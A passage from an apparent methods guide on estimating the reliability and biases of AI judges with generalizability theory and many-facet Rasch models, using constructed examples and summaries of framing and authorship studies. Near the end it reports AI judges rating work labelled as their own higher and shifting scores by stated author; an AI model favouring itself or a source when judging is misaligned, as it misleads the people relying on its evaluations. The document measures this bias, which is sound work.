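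so Eρ² is 0.60 / 0.812 = 0.74. Absolute error is 0.212 + 0.08 = 0.292, and Φ is 0.60 / 0.892 = 0.67. Even with unlimited runs, Eρ² would only reach 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

Two framings, two orders and two tones make eight combinations. With one run each:

σ²(δ) = 0.09/2 + 0.04/2 + 0.02/2 + 0.05/8 + 0.06/8 = 0.089

σ²(Δ) = 0.089 + 0.05/2 + 0.01/2 + 0.02/2 = 0.129

Eρ² is then 0.60 / 0.689 = 0.87, and Φ is 0.60 / 0.729 = 0.82. The next table compares these designs with two others that also use eight calls.

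| Framings | Orders | Tones | Runs | Calls per reply | Eρ² | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Four framings in one tone do slightly better than two framings in two tones, because framing adds more variance than tone. The difference is small, so a developer who expects varied tones should still test more than one.

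Pooling the higher interactions makes these projections a little optimistic. The calculation divides the pooled variance of 0.05 by eight, but any part of it that comes from the three-way interaction between reply, framing and position should be divided by only four. If all of it came from that interaction, Eρ² for the two-by-two-by-two design would be 0.86 instead of 0.87.

The Spearman–Brown formula, the traditional way to predict the reliability of a longer test, would be badly wrong here. It divides all the error by the number of measurements, so it predicts a reliability of 0.95 for any eight calls. Brennan gives an example with essay prompts and raters in which doubling the number of prompts raises reliability from 0.74 to 0.82, while Spearman–Brown predicts 0.85. The formula overestimates the gain because adding prompts does not reduce the error from disagreement between raters.

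Developers often use scores to estimate a system's average rather than to rank single replies. Differences between replies then add to the error. Judging more replies reduces this part of the error, but not the part from the main effects of the conditions. With 200 replies, each scored once under the same framing, order and tone, the average score has a variance of 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.86/200 = 0.084 and a standard error of 0.29 points. The usual calculation uses only 0.86/200 and gives a standard error of 0.07. With 2,000 replies it gives 0.02, although the true standard error is still 0.28.

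Messing found this pattern when AI judges scored matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' replies. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt should have contained the average over three judges and five prompts 95% of the time, but with 2,000 matches they did so only 78% of the time. When a developer compares two systems under identical conditions, the main effects cancel, but an unequal reaction to the framing does not, for instance if an expert label raises one system's scores more than the other's.

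### When framing should be fixed

All of these figures treat framing as random, so the framings in the study stand for many others. If framing is fixed instead, a reply's reaction to the chosen framing becomes part of its universe score. The component for reply by framing moves from the error to the signal, and the main effect of framing drops out of the absolute error. For one call:

| What varies between repetitions | Signal | Relative error | Eρ² |
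|---|---|---|---|
| Framing, order, tone and run | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Order, tone and run | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Run only | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.93 |

All three rows use the same judge and scores. They differ only in the claim being made, which ranges from how a reply would score under any admissible conditions to how it would score again under these exact conditions. Fixing the framing also raises Φ from 0.64 to 0.78.

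Huebner, Skar and Huang (2025), in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, show the same effect with real data. Two raters marked 419 pupils' texts on eight scales, such as vocabulary and spelling. Φ was 0.89 when the eight scales were treated as a sample of many possible scales, and 0.95 when they were treated as the only scales of interest, which makes scale a fixed facet. Huebner and colleagues warn against treating a facet as fixed just to raise reliability.

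Framing should be treated as fixed when the developer controls it and will always use the same one. If a judge is only ever prompted with "Here is a reply to the question", expert labels never appear in its input, so sensitivity to them adds no error to its scores. If users can add their own labels, framing should be treated as random. Messing similarly treats prompt wordings as random, since others would have served as well, but treats judge models as fixed because researchers choose them deliberately.

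Turn order is a fixed facet because there are only two possible orders and the design uses both. For the design with two framings, two orders and two tones, treating order as fixed moves 0.04/2 from the error to the signal and removes the main effect of order. Eρ² rises from 0.87 to 0.90 and Φ from 0.82 to 0.86. A developer who uses only one order should not claim this benefit, because the scores would contain the whole reaction to that position. In the mixed model, the term (1|order) becomes the fixed effect order, which estimates the difference between the two positions.

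When a framing is known to push scores in the wrong direction, the developer should keep the neutral framing as the target and report how far the other departs from it, instead of averaging the two. Suppose the sentence "A reviewer has already approved this reply" raises every score by 0.6 points, and the rubric gives no credit for approval. Averaging this framing with a neutral one leaves every score 0.3 points too high, and extra runs only make the inflated average more precise. If framing is fixed at these two values, generalizability theory defines the inflated average as the universe score, so the error doesn't show up in the coefficients.

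In the constructed example, the no-source framing can serve as that target. The figures of 0.87 and 0.82 are useful to a developer who can't remove the source labels and considers them all equally acceptable. A developer who wants scores unaffected by the stated source should use the no-source framing alone, and use the study to measure how much the labels would change the scores.

With framing fixed, an analyst can also estimate the other components separately for each framing. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) does this for two types of writing task, treating task type as fixed and individual tasks and raters as random. Separate estimates can reveal problems that pooling hides. In the data from Huebner and colleagues, the variance between raters is 0.00 over all scales together. Their table lists 0.21 for punctuation,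 although their text describes the variance as close to zero on every scale. Similarly, an AI judge could be consistent under three framings and erratic under the fourth.

### How uncertain the components are

The framing component of 0.05 is estimated from only four averages, no matter how many replies the judge scores. If framing effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for this component runs from about 0.016 to 0.70. Φ for one call would be 0.66 at the lower end of that interval and 0.38 at the upper end.

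Eρ² avoids this problem because it leaves out the main effect of framing. It depends on the interaction between reply and framing, and the interval for that component is only about 0.08 to 0.10. But this narrow interval assumes that untested framings interact with replies about as strongly as the four in the study, and four framings are little evidence for that.

Kishore suggests reporting an interval for every variance component, using Bayesian estimation, or treating the facet as fixed and limiting the claim to the levels tested. Bayesian estimation combines the data with a prior, which is an assumption about which variances are plausible. With only four framings, the result will depend noticeably on the prior, so a developer should try more than one prior.

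### Negative estimates

Analysis of variance estimates a component by subtracting one mean square from another, and chance can make the estimate negative even though a true variance cannot be. If the mean square for reply by tone had been 0.10 instead of 0.48, the estimate would have been (0.10 − 0.16) / 16 = −0.004. The usual explanation for a negative estimate is a true value near zero, but the SAS manual page *Negative Variance Component Estimates* also lists outliers as a cause.

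NCME notes that analysts often set negative variance estimates to zero before a D-study. This is sensible for a single projection, but Minitab's *Assessing sources of variation with variance components* points out that it biases the estimator. Over many studies, the average estimate is too high because only the negative estimates are changed.

REML software usually prevents negative estimates. Thompson (1962) proposed a restricted likelihood method for this purpose in *The Problem of Negative Estimates of Variance Components*. However, preventing a negative estimate can change the estimates of other components. In an example from Iowa State University's *Stat 471/571* course notes, the traditional estimates are −0.27 for the variance between containers and 2.00 for the remaining variance. REML changes the first to zero and the second to 1.73, because the total stays about the same. According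 to the notes, standard errors and confidence intervals can then be wrong.

For a judge study with no missing scores, a developer can run both REML and the analysis of variance. When REML estimates a component as exactly zero, the analysis of variance may give a negative estimate. A value of −0.004 is harmless, but a large negative value is a reason to look for outliers or a mistake in the model.

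### Short scales and pass-or-fail verdicts

The sum of effects treats scores as evenly spaced, so a step from 1 to 2 counts the same as a step from 4 to 5. Stanford AIMS Lab considers this assumption usually defensible when the scale has five or more roughly evenly spaced categories. The example's five-point scale only just meets these conditions.

The ends of the scale can also make a framing seem to affect replies differently when it doesn't. Suppose a lenient framing adds a point to every score below the maximum of 5. A reply with a 3 rises to 4, but a reply with a 5 stays at 5, so the analysis finds an interaction even though the judge became equally lenient toward both. If many scores are at the top, some of the estimated reply-by-framing variance may come from this limit rather than from the judge's reactions. Kishore recommends reporting the distribution of scores and repeating the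 analysis with an ordinal model, which assumes a continuous quality behind the scores and estimates the cut points at which, for example, a 3 becomes a 4.

With pass-or-fail verdicts, random variation depends on the average. If a judge passes a reply with probability *q*, the variance between repeated verdicts is *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.25 for a reply that passes half the time and 0.0475 for one that passes 95% of the time. A framing that makes passing more likely can therefore make the judge look more consistent. Repeated runs are needed because one passing verdict could come from a reply that always passes or from one that passes only some of the time.

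One remedy is to estimate the components on the log-odds scale, which has no upper or lower limit. Messing analyzed the multiple-choice test MMLU both ways. Differences between questions made up 72.2% of the variance of the average score in the ordinary analysis and 71.4% on the log-odds scale, so the main conclusion held. But the share due to prompts rose from 2.7% to 6.1%, and a change of that size in a small component could matter for a study of framing.

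### A published template

Kishore's tutorial is the closest published template for this kind of study. It covers every step from repeated runs to a check for bias, and includes model formulas and a reporting checklist. Its data are simulated, so its numbers illustrate the method but are not evidence about real AI judges. In the example, 120 learners of English each ask a professor for an extension. Three AI models score each request from 0 to 5 under four prompts, with five runs of each combination, for a total of 7,200 scores. Three simulated human raters score the same requests.

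The facets are prompts, models and runs, so a developer studying framing has to replace them with framing, order and tone. The requested output also varies between prompts, which Messing's requirement of a constant answer format would rule out.

Kishore first does the usual check of how closely repeated runs of a single combination of prompt and model agree, and gets 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the G-study, the largest source of error is disagreement between models about which requests are better, which accounts for 9.5% of the variance, compared with 6.7% for runs. A single call has an Eρ² of 0.74 and a Φ of 0.67.

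In the D-study, adding prompts and models raises Eρ² more than repeating runs does. Five runs of one prompt-model combination raise Eρ² only to 0.78, while four calls covering two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88. Running all four prompts on all three models once gives 0.93, and running each combination five times gives 0.94. Because Kishore chose the variances, this ranking of facets may not hold for a real judge.

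Kishore also built a flaw into the data: the AI scores rise more with the length of a request than the human scores do. None of the first five steps detects this. The average of the 12 AI scores correlates at 0.88 with the average human score, and the two averages differ by 0.01 standard deviations, partly because Kishore raised all the AI scores by 0.20 to match the human average. Still, a real judge could have the right average and a strong correlation with human scores while favouring long replies.

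The reliability coefficients don't detect the flaw because all the models share it under every prompt. If a request's length raises its score, it does so in every condition, so the increase counts as variance between requests, which the coefficients treat as signal. That variance is 1.089 in the AI scores and 0.871 in the human scores. A shared bias therefore doesn't lower Eρ² and can raise it. In the constructed framing example, a preference for long replies under all four framings would likewise be part of the 0.60.

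Kishore's sixth step tests for length bias by checking whether the AI score minus the human score depends on length. This difference grows by 0.23 points for every 9.5 extra words (one standard deviation of length). Length correlates at 0.56 with the AI scores and 0.38 with the human scores. Developers can run the same test on other features that should not matter, such as spelling or polite phrases.

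The test needs human scores for at least some of the replies, and it assumes that the AI and human scores use the same unit. If the AI scores are more spread out, the difference between the two scores will be larger for good replies than for poor ones, and anything correlated with quality will look like a bias. Kishore suggests including the human average in the regression to guard against this. After any remedy, such as an instruction to ignore length, the developer has to re-estimate the variance components, because the new prompt may change them.

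## Estimating how far each framing shifts the scores

A many-facet Rasch model estimates a severity for each framing, so a developer can see which of the four framings lowers the scores and by how much. The variance component for framing, which is 0.05 in the constructed study, doesn't show either. The Rasch model also accounts for the fact that scores can't go past the ends of the scale, because it models the probability of each score instead of the score itself.

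### The many-facet equation

For one reply under one combination of conditions, the model is

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − judge − framing − order − tone − threshold(k)

P(k) is the probability that the judge gives the reply a score of k, so the left side is the log-odds of that score over the next lower one. The quality term describes the reply, and the next four terms are the severities of the judge, the framing, the reply's position and the tone of the request. The model subtracts the severities, so a positive severity makes high scores less likely. Threshold(k) is the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k, and a five-point scale has four such steps. If all severities are zero and a reply's quality equals Threshold(k), the reply is equally likely to score k − 1 or k.

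All the terms are in logits. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses an equation of this form for ratings of summaries, with a term for the aspect being rated instead of terms for framing, order and tone. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applies a many-facet model to AI essay graders, whose severity shifted between versions.

The equation is additive, so a framing has the same severity for every reply and judge. A real framing may be more severe for some replies or judges than for others, so the analyst has to check.

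### What half a logit does to a score

In this hypothetical example, human raters have scored the same 200 replies, and their scores give thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The analyst anchors the thresholds, which means keeping them at these values when adding the AI judge. One reply has a quality of 0.5, and all severities are zero.

Each score's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A score of 1 has a weight of 1, and each higher score's weight is the previous weight times e^(quality − severities − threshold). The four multipliers are e^(0.5 + 1.5) = e², e¹, e⁰ and e⁻¹, so the five weights are 1, 7.39, 20.09, 20.09 and 7.39, which sum to 55.95. If the framing "Here is an AI's reply to the question" is harsher by 0.5 logits, quality minus severities falls from 0.5 to 0, and the rest of the calculation is the same.

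| Score | No-source framing | Framing harsher by 0.5 logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| 3 | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| 4 | 35.9% | 24.4% |
| 5 | 13.2% | 5.4% |
| Expected score | 3.46 | 3.00 |

The chance of a 4 or 5 falls from 49% to 30%. For each pair of adjacent scores, the odds of the higher score over the lower one fall to 61% of what they were, because e^(−0.5) is 0.61.

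The same half logit lowers an excellent reply's expected score by far less, from 4.79 to 4.67 if the quality is 3. An analysis of variance on the raw scores would count the difference between the two drops as an interaction, but in the Rasch model the framing is equally severe on both replies.

### Fixing zero and linking the conditions

Adding 1 logit to the quality of every reply and to the severity of every framing changes no prediction, so the analyst has to choose where zero is. In the Council of Europe chapter, Eckes set the average severity of the raters and the average difficulty of the criteria to zero, made the thresholds sum to zero and left the examinees free. In a framing study, setting the no-source framing to zero is more convenient, because the other severities are then differences from the control. Setting the average of the four framings to zero would put three of them at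 −0.125 and the AI framing at 0.375, still 0.5 apart.

A similar problem arises if replies are nested within framings. Suppose half of the replies appear only with no source or a person as the source, and the other half only with an AI or an expert. We can then add 1 logit to both the quality of the second half and the severity of its two framings without changing any prediction. We can't do this if some replies appear under all four framings, because raising their quality would also change the predictions for the first two framings.

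Raters can be linked even if each scores only some of the examinees. With four raters and ten examinees, a full design has 40 pairings, but the Council of Europe chapter shows that 13 are enough if all four raters score one of the examinees. In the chapter's data, one rater scored two of the essays scored by each of the other 17 raters. Without that rater, the panel would have split into three groups, with no way to compare severity between them.

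Such a thin link is risky for framings, though. If the one shared reply happens to react oddly to the expert framing, every comparison with that framing will be off. A developer who can't afford the full design could judge 30 replies under all the framings and the rest under one each. (Linacre's rule of thumb asks for at least 30 scores for each value of a facet and 10 for each score category.)

### How the software estimates severities

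The program starts from rough values and calculates an expected score for each call. If the actual scores under the AI framing total less than the expected ones, it raises that framing's severity. It adjusts the values for every reply, position, tone and threshold in the same way, and repeats the cycle until the expected totals match the actual ones. This works even when scores are missing, because the program only compares totals over the calls that produced a score. But a reply that scores 5 in all 48 calls has no finite estimate, because raising its estimated quality would always improve the fit.

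This method is joint maximum likelihood, which Linacre's program FACETS uses. Critics object that its estimates are not guaranteed to approach the true values as the data grow. Programs such as ConQuest and eRm use other forms of maximum likelihood. The Council of Europe chapter cites authors who consider the differences negligible for many practical purposes.

Each framing in the constructed study has 2,400 scores, so its severity has a standard error of about 0.02 logits. The program calculates this figure as if every score were independent evidence. If the judge's second run nearly always repeats the first, the second run adds little evidence and the true standard error is larger.

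### Finding interactions with bias analysis

Suppose a developer adds a second judge to the constructed study, and the AI framing is harsher by 0.5 logits for the first judge and has no effect on the second. The additive model would report a severity of 0.25, which is wrong for both. To allow for such cases, the analyst adds interaction terms:

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − judge − framing − order − tone − (judge by framing) − (reply by framing) − threshold(k)

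The judge-by-framing term would be +0.25 for the first judge and −0.25 for the second. Similarly, the reply-by-framing term is the extra severity of a framing towards a particular reply.

Rasch analysts usually estimate these terms with a two-step procedure called bias analysis. They fit the additive model, then hold its estimates fixed and calculate how much extra severity each combination would need for its expected scores to match the actual ones. Dividing that amount by its standard error gives a *t* value, and a common rule flags any combination with a *t* of at least 2 or at most −2.

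The earlier reply with a quality of 0.5 has 12 scores under the AI framing. The additive model predicts an average of 3.00, for a total of 36, but suppose the scores add up to only 26. An extra severity of 0.95 logits would lower the expected total to 26. This estimate has a standard error of 0.33, so *t* is 2.9 and the analysis flags the reply. Correcting this reply's scores by the general 0.5 logits would leave most of the framing's effect in place.

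The study has 800 combinations of reply and framing, so if chance alone flags 5% of them, the developer will have 40 false alarms to check. A stricter cut-off reduces these, but with only 12 scores per combination it also misses many real interactions. Testing a specific suspicion, such as that the AI framing is harsher on replies that give medical advice, is often better because it estimates one term from the scores of many replies. Eckes used both approaches with the German writing test. An open search over 54 combinations of rater and criterion flagged 18.5% of them, which means many raters were stricter on some criteria than on others. A test of whether individual raters treated men and women differently found no significant cases.

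### Scores that fit badly and scores that fit too well

Fit statistics measure how far the actual scores lie from the expected ones, relative to the random variation that the model predicts. For each score, the analyst calculates

z = (score − expected score) / √(predicted variance)

Outfit is the average of z². Infit is the sum of the squared differences between actual and expected scores, divided by the sum of the predicted variances. The analyst can calculate both for a judge, a framing or a reply. If the model is right, both statistics are close to 1. Values above 1 mean more scatter than predicted, and values below 1 mean less. Linacre regards values from 0.5 to 1.5 as useful, while other analysts prefer 0.7 to 1.3.

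Outfit is more sensitive than infit to rare, surprising scores. Suppose 99 scores vary as much as the model predicts and the hundredth is a 2 for the excellent reply, whose expected score is 4.79. The predicted variance for that reply is 0.20, so z² is 39. Outfit rises to about 1.4, but infit rises only to about 1.1. With an AI judge, a high outfit and a normal infit suggest a few freak scores, perhaps from a parsing error, so the raw outputs are worth checking.

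AI judges often have the opposite problem, in that their scores are more predictable than the model expects. In the constructed study, the scores of a single reply have a variance of 0.26 after allowing for the average effects of framing, order and tone, while the thresholds taken from human raters predict about 0.9. The judge's infit is therefore about 0.3. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) reports the same pattern for a language model that answered questionnaires in the role of various people. On a scale calibrated with human answers, 12 of the 14 questions had an infit between 0.45 and 0.68, compared with 0.80 to 1.27 for humans. When the model answered repeatedly in the same role, its answers varied about a third as much as the human scale implied.

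This overfit disappears if the analyst estimates the scale from the AI's own scores, but doing so changes the units. Logits express odds, so when a judge hardly varies, a small difference in quality produces extreme odds and the whole scale stretches. In the questionnaire study, the determinism appeared as a wider spread of difficulties and thresholds. The constructed judge's own thresholds would be roughly 4 logits apart instead of 1, and the AI framing would be harsher by almost 2 logits instead of 0.5, although it would still lower an average reply's score by just under half a point. Developers should therefore convert shifts from logits to points before comparing judges that were calibrated separately.

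The 49% and 30% in the half-logit example apply to a rater whose scores vary as much as the human raters' did. The AI judge overfits, so repeated calls to it would mostly return the same score.

A low infit has other possible causes. Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, note that it can occur when raters overuse the middle of the scale or let their overall impression influence every criterion. Correlating the residuals (actual minus expected scores) with the expected scores can help detect overuse of the middle. A judge with this tendency scores good replies lower than expected and poor replies higher, so the correlation is negative. Repeated calls under identical conditions give more direct evidence of determinism.

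### Separation reliability and adjusted scores

Separation reliability is the share of the variance between estimated severities that isn't estimation error:

separation reliability = (variance of the estimates − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimates

A high separation reliability is good for replies, because it means the study can tell them apart, but bad for framings, because it means they differ in severity. The raters in Eckes's data had a separation reliability of 0.98.

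Separation reliability doesn't show whether the differences between framings are large, because with 2,400 scores per framing even tiny differences are detectable. If one of the four framings is harsher by 0.5 logits, the reliability is 0.99. It is still above 0.8 if that framing is harsher by only 0.1 logits, which is less than a tenth of a point.

Once the severities are estimated, the analyst can use the model to convert each reply's quality back into the score it would get under reference conditions, which Rasch analysts call a fair average. A reply that appeared only under the AI framing and averaged 3.00 would get an adjusted score of 3.46. In the German writing test, adjusting for the raters' severity changed the final level of 53 examinees, or 17.3%. One of them averaged 4.33 with the two most severe raters on the panel and had an adjusted score of 4.84.

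Eckes adjusted scores to the average rater, which doesn't help if the whole panel is too harsh. For framings, the no-source control is a better reference than the average framing. An adjustment also can't correct for interactions, so a developer should rescore any flagged replies under the control framing rather than rely on their adjusted scores.

### When the judge picks the better of two replies

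The usual model for pairwise verdicts is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one reply to another equal the difference in their quality. With a term for position, it becomes

ln(P(A wins) / P(B wins)) = quality of A − quality of B + position

when A comes first, and

ln(P(A wins) / P(B wins)) = quality of A − quality of B − position

when B comes first. A positive position term favours whichever reply comes first.

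In another constructed case, A is better than B by 0.4 logits, and coming first adds 0.6 to the log-odds of winning. With A first, its log-odds are 1.0 and it wins 73% of the time. With A second, they are −0.2 and it wins 45% of the time, so the order determines which one wins more often. The difference in quality is half the sum of the two log-odds, or 0.4, and the position effect is half their difference, or 0.6. If A always came first, the developer would only know that the quality difference and the position effect add up to 1.0. Studies of real judges have estimated such position effects.

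The pairwise model is closely related to the Rasch model. Suppose a judge passes or fails replies A and B separately, and exactly one of them passes. Under the Rasch model, the log-odds that A is the one that passed equal A's quality minus B's, because the judge's severity is the same for both and cancels out. If both replies have the same framing, its severity also cancels out, so the developer can't estimate it from pairwise data. If the framings differ, the developer adds the severity of B's framing to the log-odds and subtracts the severity of A's.

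A framing applied to the whole comparison can still affect the verdict by changing the position term, for example if a warning about high stakes makes the judge read the second reply more carefully. To test this, the model needs an interaction between framing and position. Replies to different questions are never compared with each other, so nothing links their qualities to a common scale unless the developer estimates one quality for each system instead of one for each reply.

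### One severity per framing, or a separate curve

Analysts disagree about what to do when the additive model fits poorly. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, follow the Rasch tradition, which requires the data to fit the model. They treat poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the concept being measured, and not as a reason to adopt a more flexible model. Choi and colleagues use a graded response model, which gives each version of a prompt its own thresholds and its own discrimination:

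P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−discrimination × (quality − threshold(k))))

Discrimination measures how sharply a prompt separates good replies from poor ones. Suppose two prompts have the same threshold for a score of 4, but the first has a discrimination of 1 and the second has a discrimination of 2. A reply half a logit above the threshold has a 62% chance of scoring at least 4 under the first prompt and a 73% chance under the second. For a reply half a logit below the threshold, the chances are 38% and 27%. The second prompt is more lenient on good replies and harsher on poor ones, so neither prompt is more severe overall.

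Choi and colleagues reject the partial credit model, a Rasch-type model with separate thresholds for each prompt, because it assumes that all prompts discriminate equally well. Rasch analysts want that assumption because, if it holds, the difference in severity between two framings is the same for every reply, and a developer can correct for it with one number.

Sachdeva and Boudol tested nine language models on social media comments that human annotators had already rated for hatefulness, using ten questions on topics ranging from disrespect to calls for genocide. They anchored the comments and questions to the human scale, then estimated each model's severity. A more severe rater is less likely to call a given comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median human, with gaps ranging from 0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to more than 1 logit for Llama 3.3 70B.

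The result most relevant to framing is that reversing the order of the ten questions, with each comment unchanged, made most of the models more severe. The change was significant for four models, whose odds of choosing the next more hateful answer fell by a factor of between 1.31 and 1.84, or 0.27 to 0.61 logits. The half-logit framing effect in the constructed example is therefore a realistic size for a prompt effect. Asking the questions one at a time changed the severity of MiniMax M2.5 by 0.63 logits, although Sachdeva and Boudol describe the severities as largely consistent under this change.

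They also found many departures from additivity, with significant results for 30 of the 90 interactions between model and question and 82 of the 126 between model and the group that a comment targeted. All nine models, for example, were more inclined to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than their general severity predicts. With this many interactions, a single severity summarises a model's behaviour poorly, but the additive model provided the baseline for detecting them. The study used one answer per comment, so it can't separate these effects from variation between runs as well as a design with repeats could.

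For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds came out in the wrong order, which suggests that the AI raters didn't use the five answers as a graded scale. They still agreed well with each other on the question about violence (0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). A graded response model can't show disordered thresholds, because it forces them into ascending order. It is debatable how serious the disorder is, since the mathematics of Rasch models doesn't require ordered thresholds, according to the Council of Europe chapter.

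Choi and colleagues tested seven judges on summaries, dialogue, assistant replies and generated images. Each judge scored every item using the original prompt and three versions of it with only small changes, such as typos. To measure consistency, the researchers grouped the items that received the same score and calculated how much the estimated quality varied within the groups. They then compared this variation across the four prompts and counted a relative difference under 0.10 as consistent.

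No judge passed every criterion. For images, the differences ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, although the judges separated good images from poor ones with a reliability of 0.80 to 0.96, above the study's cut-off of 0.7. More detailed instructions often helped. When GPT-4o rated how natural a dialogue reply sounded, the difference fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with fuller definitions, and to 0.01 when it also had to reason before scoring.

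This measure of consistency isn't suited to finding severe framings. If a framing lowered every score by one point, the same items would still be grouped together, and the measure would be zero. The shift would show up in the thresholds of the graded response model. Choi and colleagues don't compare judges on thresholds, though, because judges that never use some scores have fewer thresholds.

The additive model is the better choice when data are limited, or when a developer wants to rank framings by severity or correct scores for them. In the constructed study it has 9 free parameters, not counting those for the replies (3 for framing, 1 for order, 2 for tone and 3 for the thresholds). Giving each of the 24 combinations its own discrimination and four thresholds would take 120. The graded response model is better when a framing changes how widely the judge spreads its scores. If a framing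 pulls every score towards 3, it lowers the scores of good replies and raises those of poor ones, so the additive model's severity estimate may be near zero. The graded response model also suits a developer with a fixed pass mark and plenty of data, who can compare the threshold for a pass under each framing and ignore the rest of the scale.

An intermediate option is to keep a common discrimination and give each framing its own thresholds. The analyst could also multiply the thresholds by a weight for each framing, as Eckes and Jin do for each rater. A large weight pushes the thresholds apart, so more scores land in the middle. Jin and Wang, who proposed the rater-weight model, found in simulations that leaving out the weights biased the estimates when raters differed in their use of the middle scores, while including them unnecessarily did little harm. A sensible approach is to start with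 the additive model, check whether the scores are equally spread under each framing, and add weights or separate thresholds only if they aren't.

### What severities and variance components each leave out

Very different patterns of framing effects can produce the same variance component. In the constructed study, the component would be 0.05 if one framing lowered scores by 0.45 points and the other three had no effect, which is close to the half-logit case. It would also be 0.05 if one framing raised scores by 0.45 points, or if scores under two framings were 0.39 points higher than under the other two. The developer would respond differently in each case, and the Rasch severities distinguish them.

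But severities describe only the framings in the study. Variance components are needed to predict how much a new framing is likely to shift the scores and to decide how many framings the judge should average over. The standard Rasch output also doesn't separate run-to-run noise from higher-order interactions in the remaining scatter, so it can't show whether adding runs or adding conditions would improve reliability more.

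One model can estimate both a variance component for each facet and a value for each examinee, question and rater. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2018) describes such a model by Jinnie Choi and Mark Wilson, which treats examinees, questions and raters as random effects on the log-odds scale. For a judge that gives pass-or-fail verdicts, a developer can fit a model of this kind with the R package lme4, using glmer instead of lmer. The model pulls the estimated severity of a framing with few scores towards the average of all framings, which makes the estimate more stable but understates how unusual that framing is.

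## Evidence on conversational framing

In the many-facet Rasch model, a framing effect can be a uniform shift in severity, a judge-by-framing interaction or a reply-by-framing interaction. Most framing experiments report averages or percentages instead of fitting such a model, but readers can often tell from these numbers which term the effect belongs to.

### Stated authorship

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models how far they agreed with short statements on 24 political, social and health topics. The four models, o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral, had also written the 4,800 statements. Each model scored every statement under 10 conditions, for a total of 192,000 scores. The conditions differed in the author named: no author, a person, a person from China, France or the USA, a language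 model, or one of the four models by name.

When the statements had no attributed author, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing them to a language model lowered agreement by 0.85 points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek and 0.34 for Grok 2, but raised it by 0.60 for o3-mini. A single severity for this framing would average these changes to a drop of about a quarter of a point, which is the wrong direction for o3-mini, so part of the effect belongs in the judge-by-framing term.

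Attributing the statements to a person from China had a much larger effect, but mainly on some topics. On international relations, agreement fell by 24.43 points for DeepSeek, 14.22 for Grok 2, 4.51 for Mistral (not statistically significant) and 2.64 for o3-mini. DeepSeek's agreement fell by 23.19 points on the war in Ukraine but rose by 1.17 on the war in Gaza. These differences between topics are a reply-by-framing interaction, which also varies between judges. Each judge scored each statement only once per condition, so the effect of framing on a single statement can't be separated from chance, but each topic has 200 statements to average over.

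Germani and Spitale conclude that the models judge statements from the viewpoint they expect the author to have. DeepSeek reported 85% agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when the author was described as "a person", but 0% when the author was "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to hold the opposite view. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal healthcare similarly fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American. Asking the models how much they agreed may have encouraged this behaviour, and a rubric for factual accuracy would leave less room for it.

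In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested the effect of authorship on a narrower question, the quality of writing from 0 to 10. Three models scored four of Popov's own documents under six filenames. One filename had no name, and the others each included one of Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each model scored each combination of document and filename 152 times, for 10,944 scores. Compared with filenames that had no name or Sergey, those with an AI's name changed the average score by −0.09 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, +0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and −0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon.

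These small averages hide larger effects on individual documents. With Claude in the filename instead of a rival AI, Sonnet's scores changed by −0.56 for a book extract, −0.49 for an article on chess, −0.09 for a teaching assignment and +0.75 for an exam answer. The average is only −0.10. With 152 repetitions, the standard errors are 0.03 or less, so chance can't explain the differences. Popov also split the filename effects into a part common to all documents and a part specific to each document:

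| Judge | Standard deviation, common part | Standard deviation, document-specific part | Common share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.07 | 0.06 | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.11 | 0.09 | 62% |

The common part corresponds to the main effect of framing in a G-study, and the document-specific part to the reply-by-framing interaction. Four documents are too few to estimate each part's share precisely, but in a second experiment with 90 AI-written texts, the effect of a name also depended on the document.

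The effect of the filename also depended on how the document reached the judge. For the exam answer, the Claude filename raised Sonnet's score by 0.69 points when the text was in the prompt. The filename made almost no difference (+0.01) in a different software environment, and it lowered the score by 0.28 when the judge opened an uploaded file. Developers should therefore test authorship labels in the same setup in which the judge will be used.

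Some label effects look more uniform. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores judges gave identical work when it was labeled as their own or as another's. The "own" label raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points on all four criteria. For the two true sources, scores averaged 4.92 and 4.91 with the "own" label and 4.50 and 4.48 with the "other" label. A mixed-effects model showed an effect of the label but no interaction between the label and the true source. Such a shift is best modeled as a change in the judge's severity, although it could still vary from one piece of work to another, as it did for Popov's documents.

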